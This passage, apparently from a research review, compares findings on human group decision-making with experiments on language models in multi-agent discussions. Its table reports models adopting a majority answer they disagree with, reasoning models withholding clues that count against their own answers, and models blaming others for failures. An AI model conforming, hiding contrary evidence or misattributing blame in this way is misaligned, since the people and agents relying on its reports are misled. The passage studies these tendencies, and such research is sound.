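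Of the 125 labels the students put on the critic's objections, 50 percent were "useful" and 26 percent were "not useful". One student said it was hard not to think about the objections because they had some validity. This suggests that a staged objection can affect people who know it is staged, although the study had no sincere critic for comparison.

### Each finding applied to models

In the table, "supported" means that experiments have found similar behaviour in models, whatever causes it. "Unsupported" means that the available evidence suggests models behave differently.

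| Finding about people | Mechanism in people | For models | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members go along with a majority they disagree with | Fear of social cost | Supported | Models often post the majority's answer, especially when told to value cohesion, but several also adopt it in private |
| Assigned critics argue half-heartedly | Reluctance to argue what one does not believe | Unsupported | The critical role mostly held up against the facts, though some models rarely oppose a correct answer |
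| Assigned dissent has less effect than sincere dissent | Listeners discount a staged objection | Untested | Experiments have hidden the critic's assignment from the receiving model |
| Conflict makes members less willing to accept the decision | Resentment | Untested | Models counterattack less than people, but nobody has measured their later cooperation |
| Groups overlook facts that only one member knows | Members discuss shared facts and favour their first choice | Supported | Reasoning models keep back clues that count against their own answers |
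| Dissent improves decisions by breaking early agreement | Discussion becomes more intense and less one-sided | Supported | The Catfish agent raised accuracy on hard medical questions, but the gain was only just clear of chance |
| People excuse their own failures and blame others for theirs | Actors and observers explain the same event differently | Supported | All six models showed the pattern when only their role changed |
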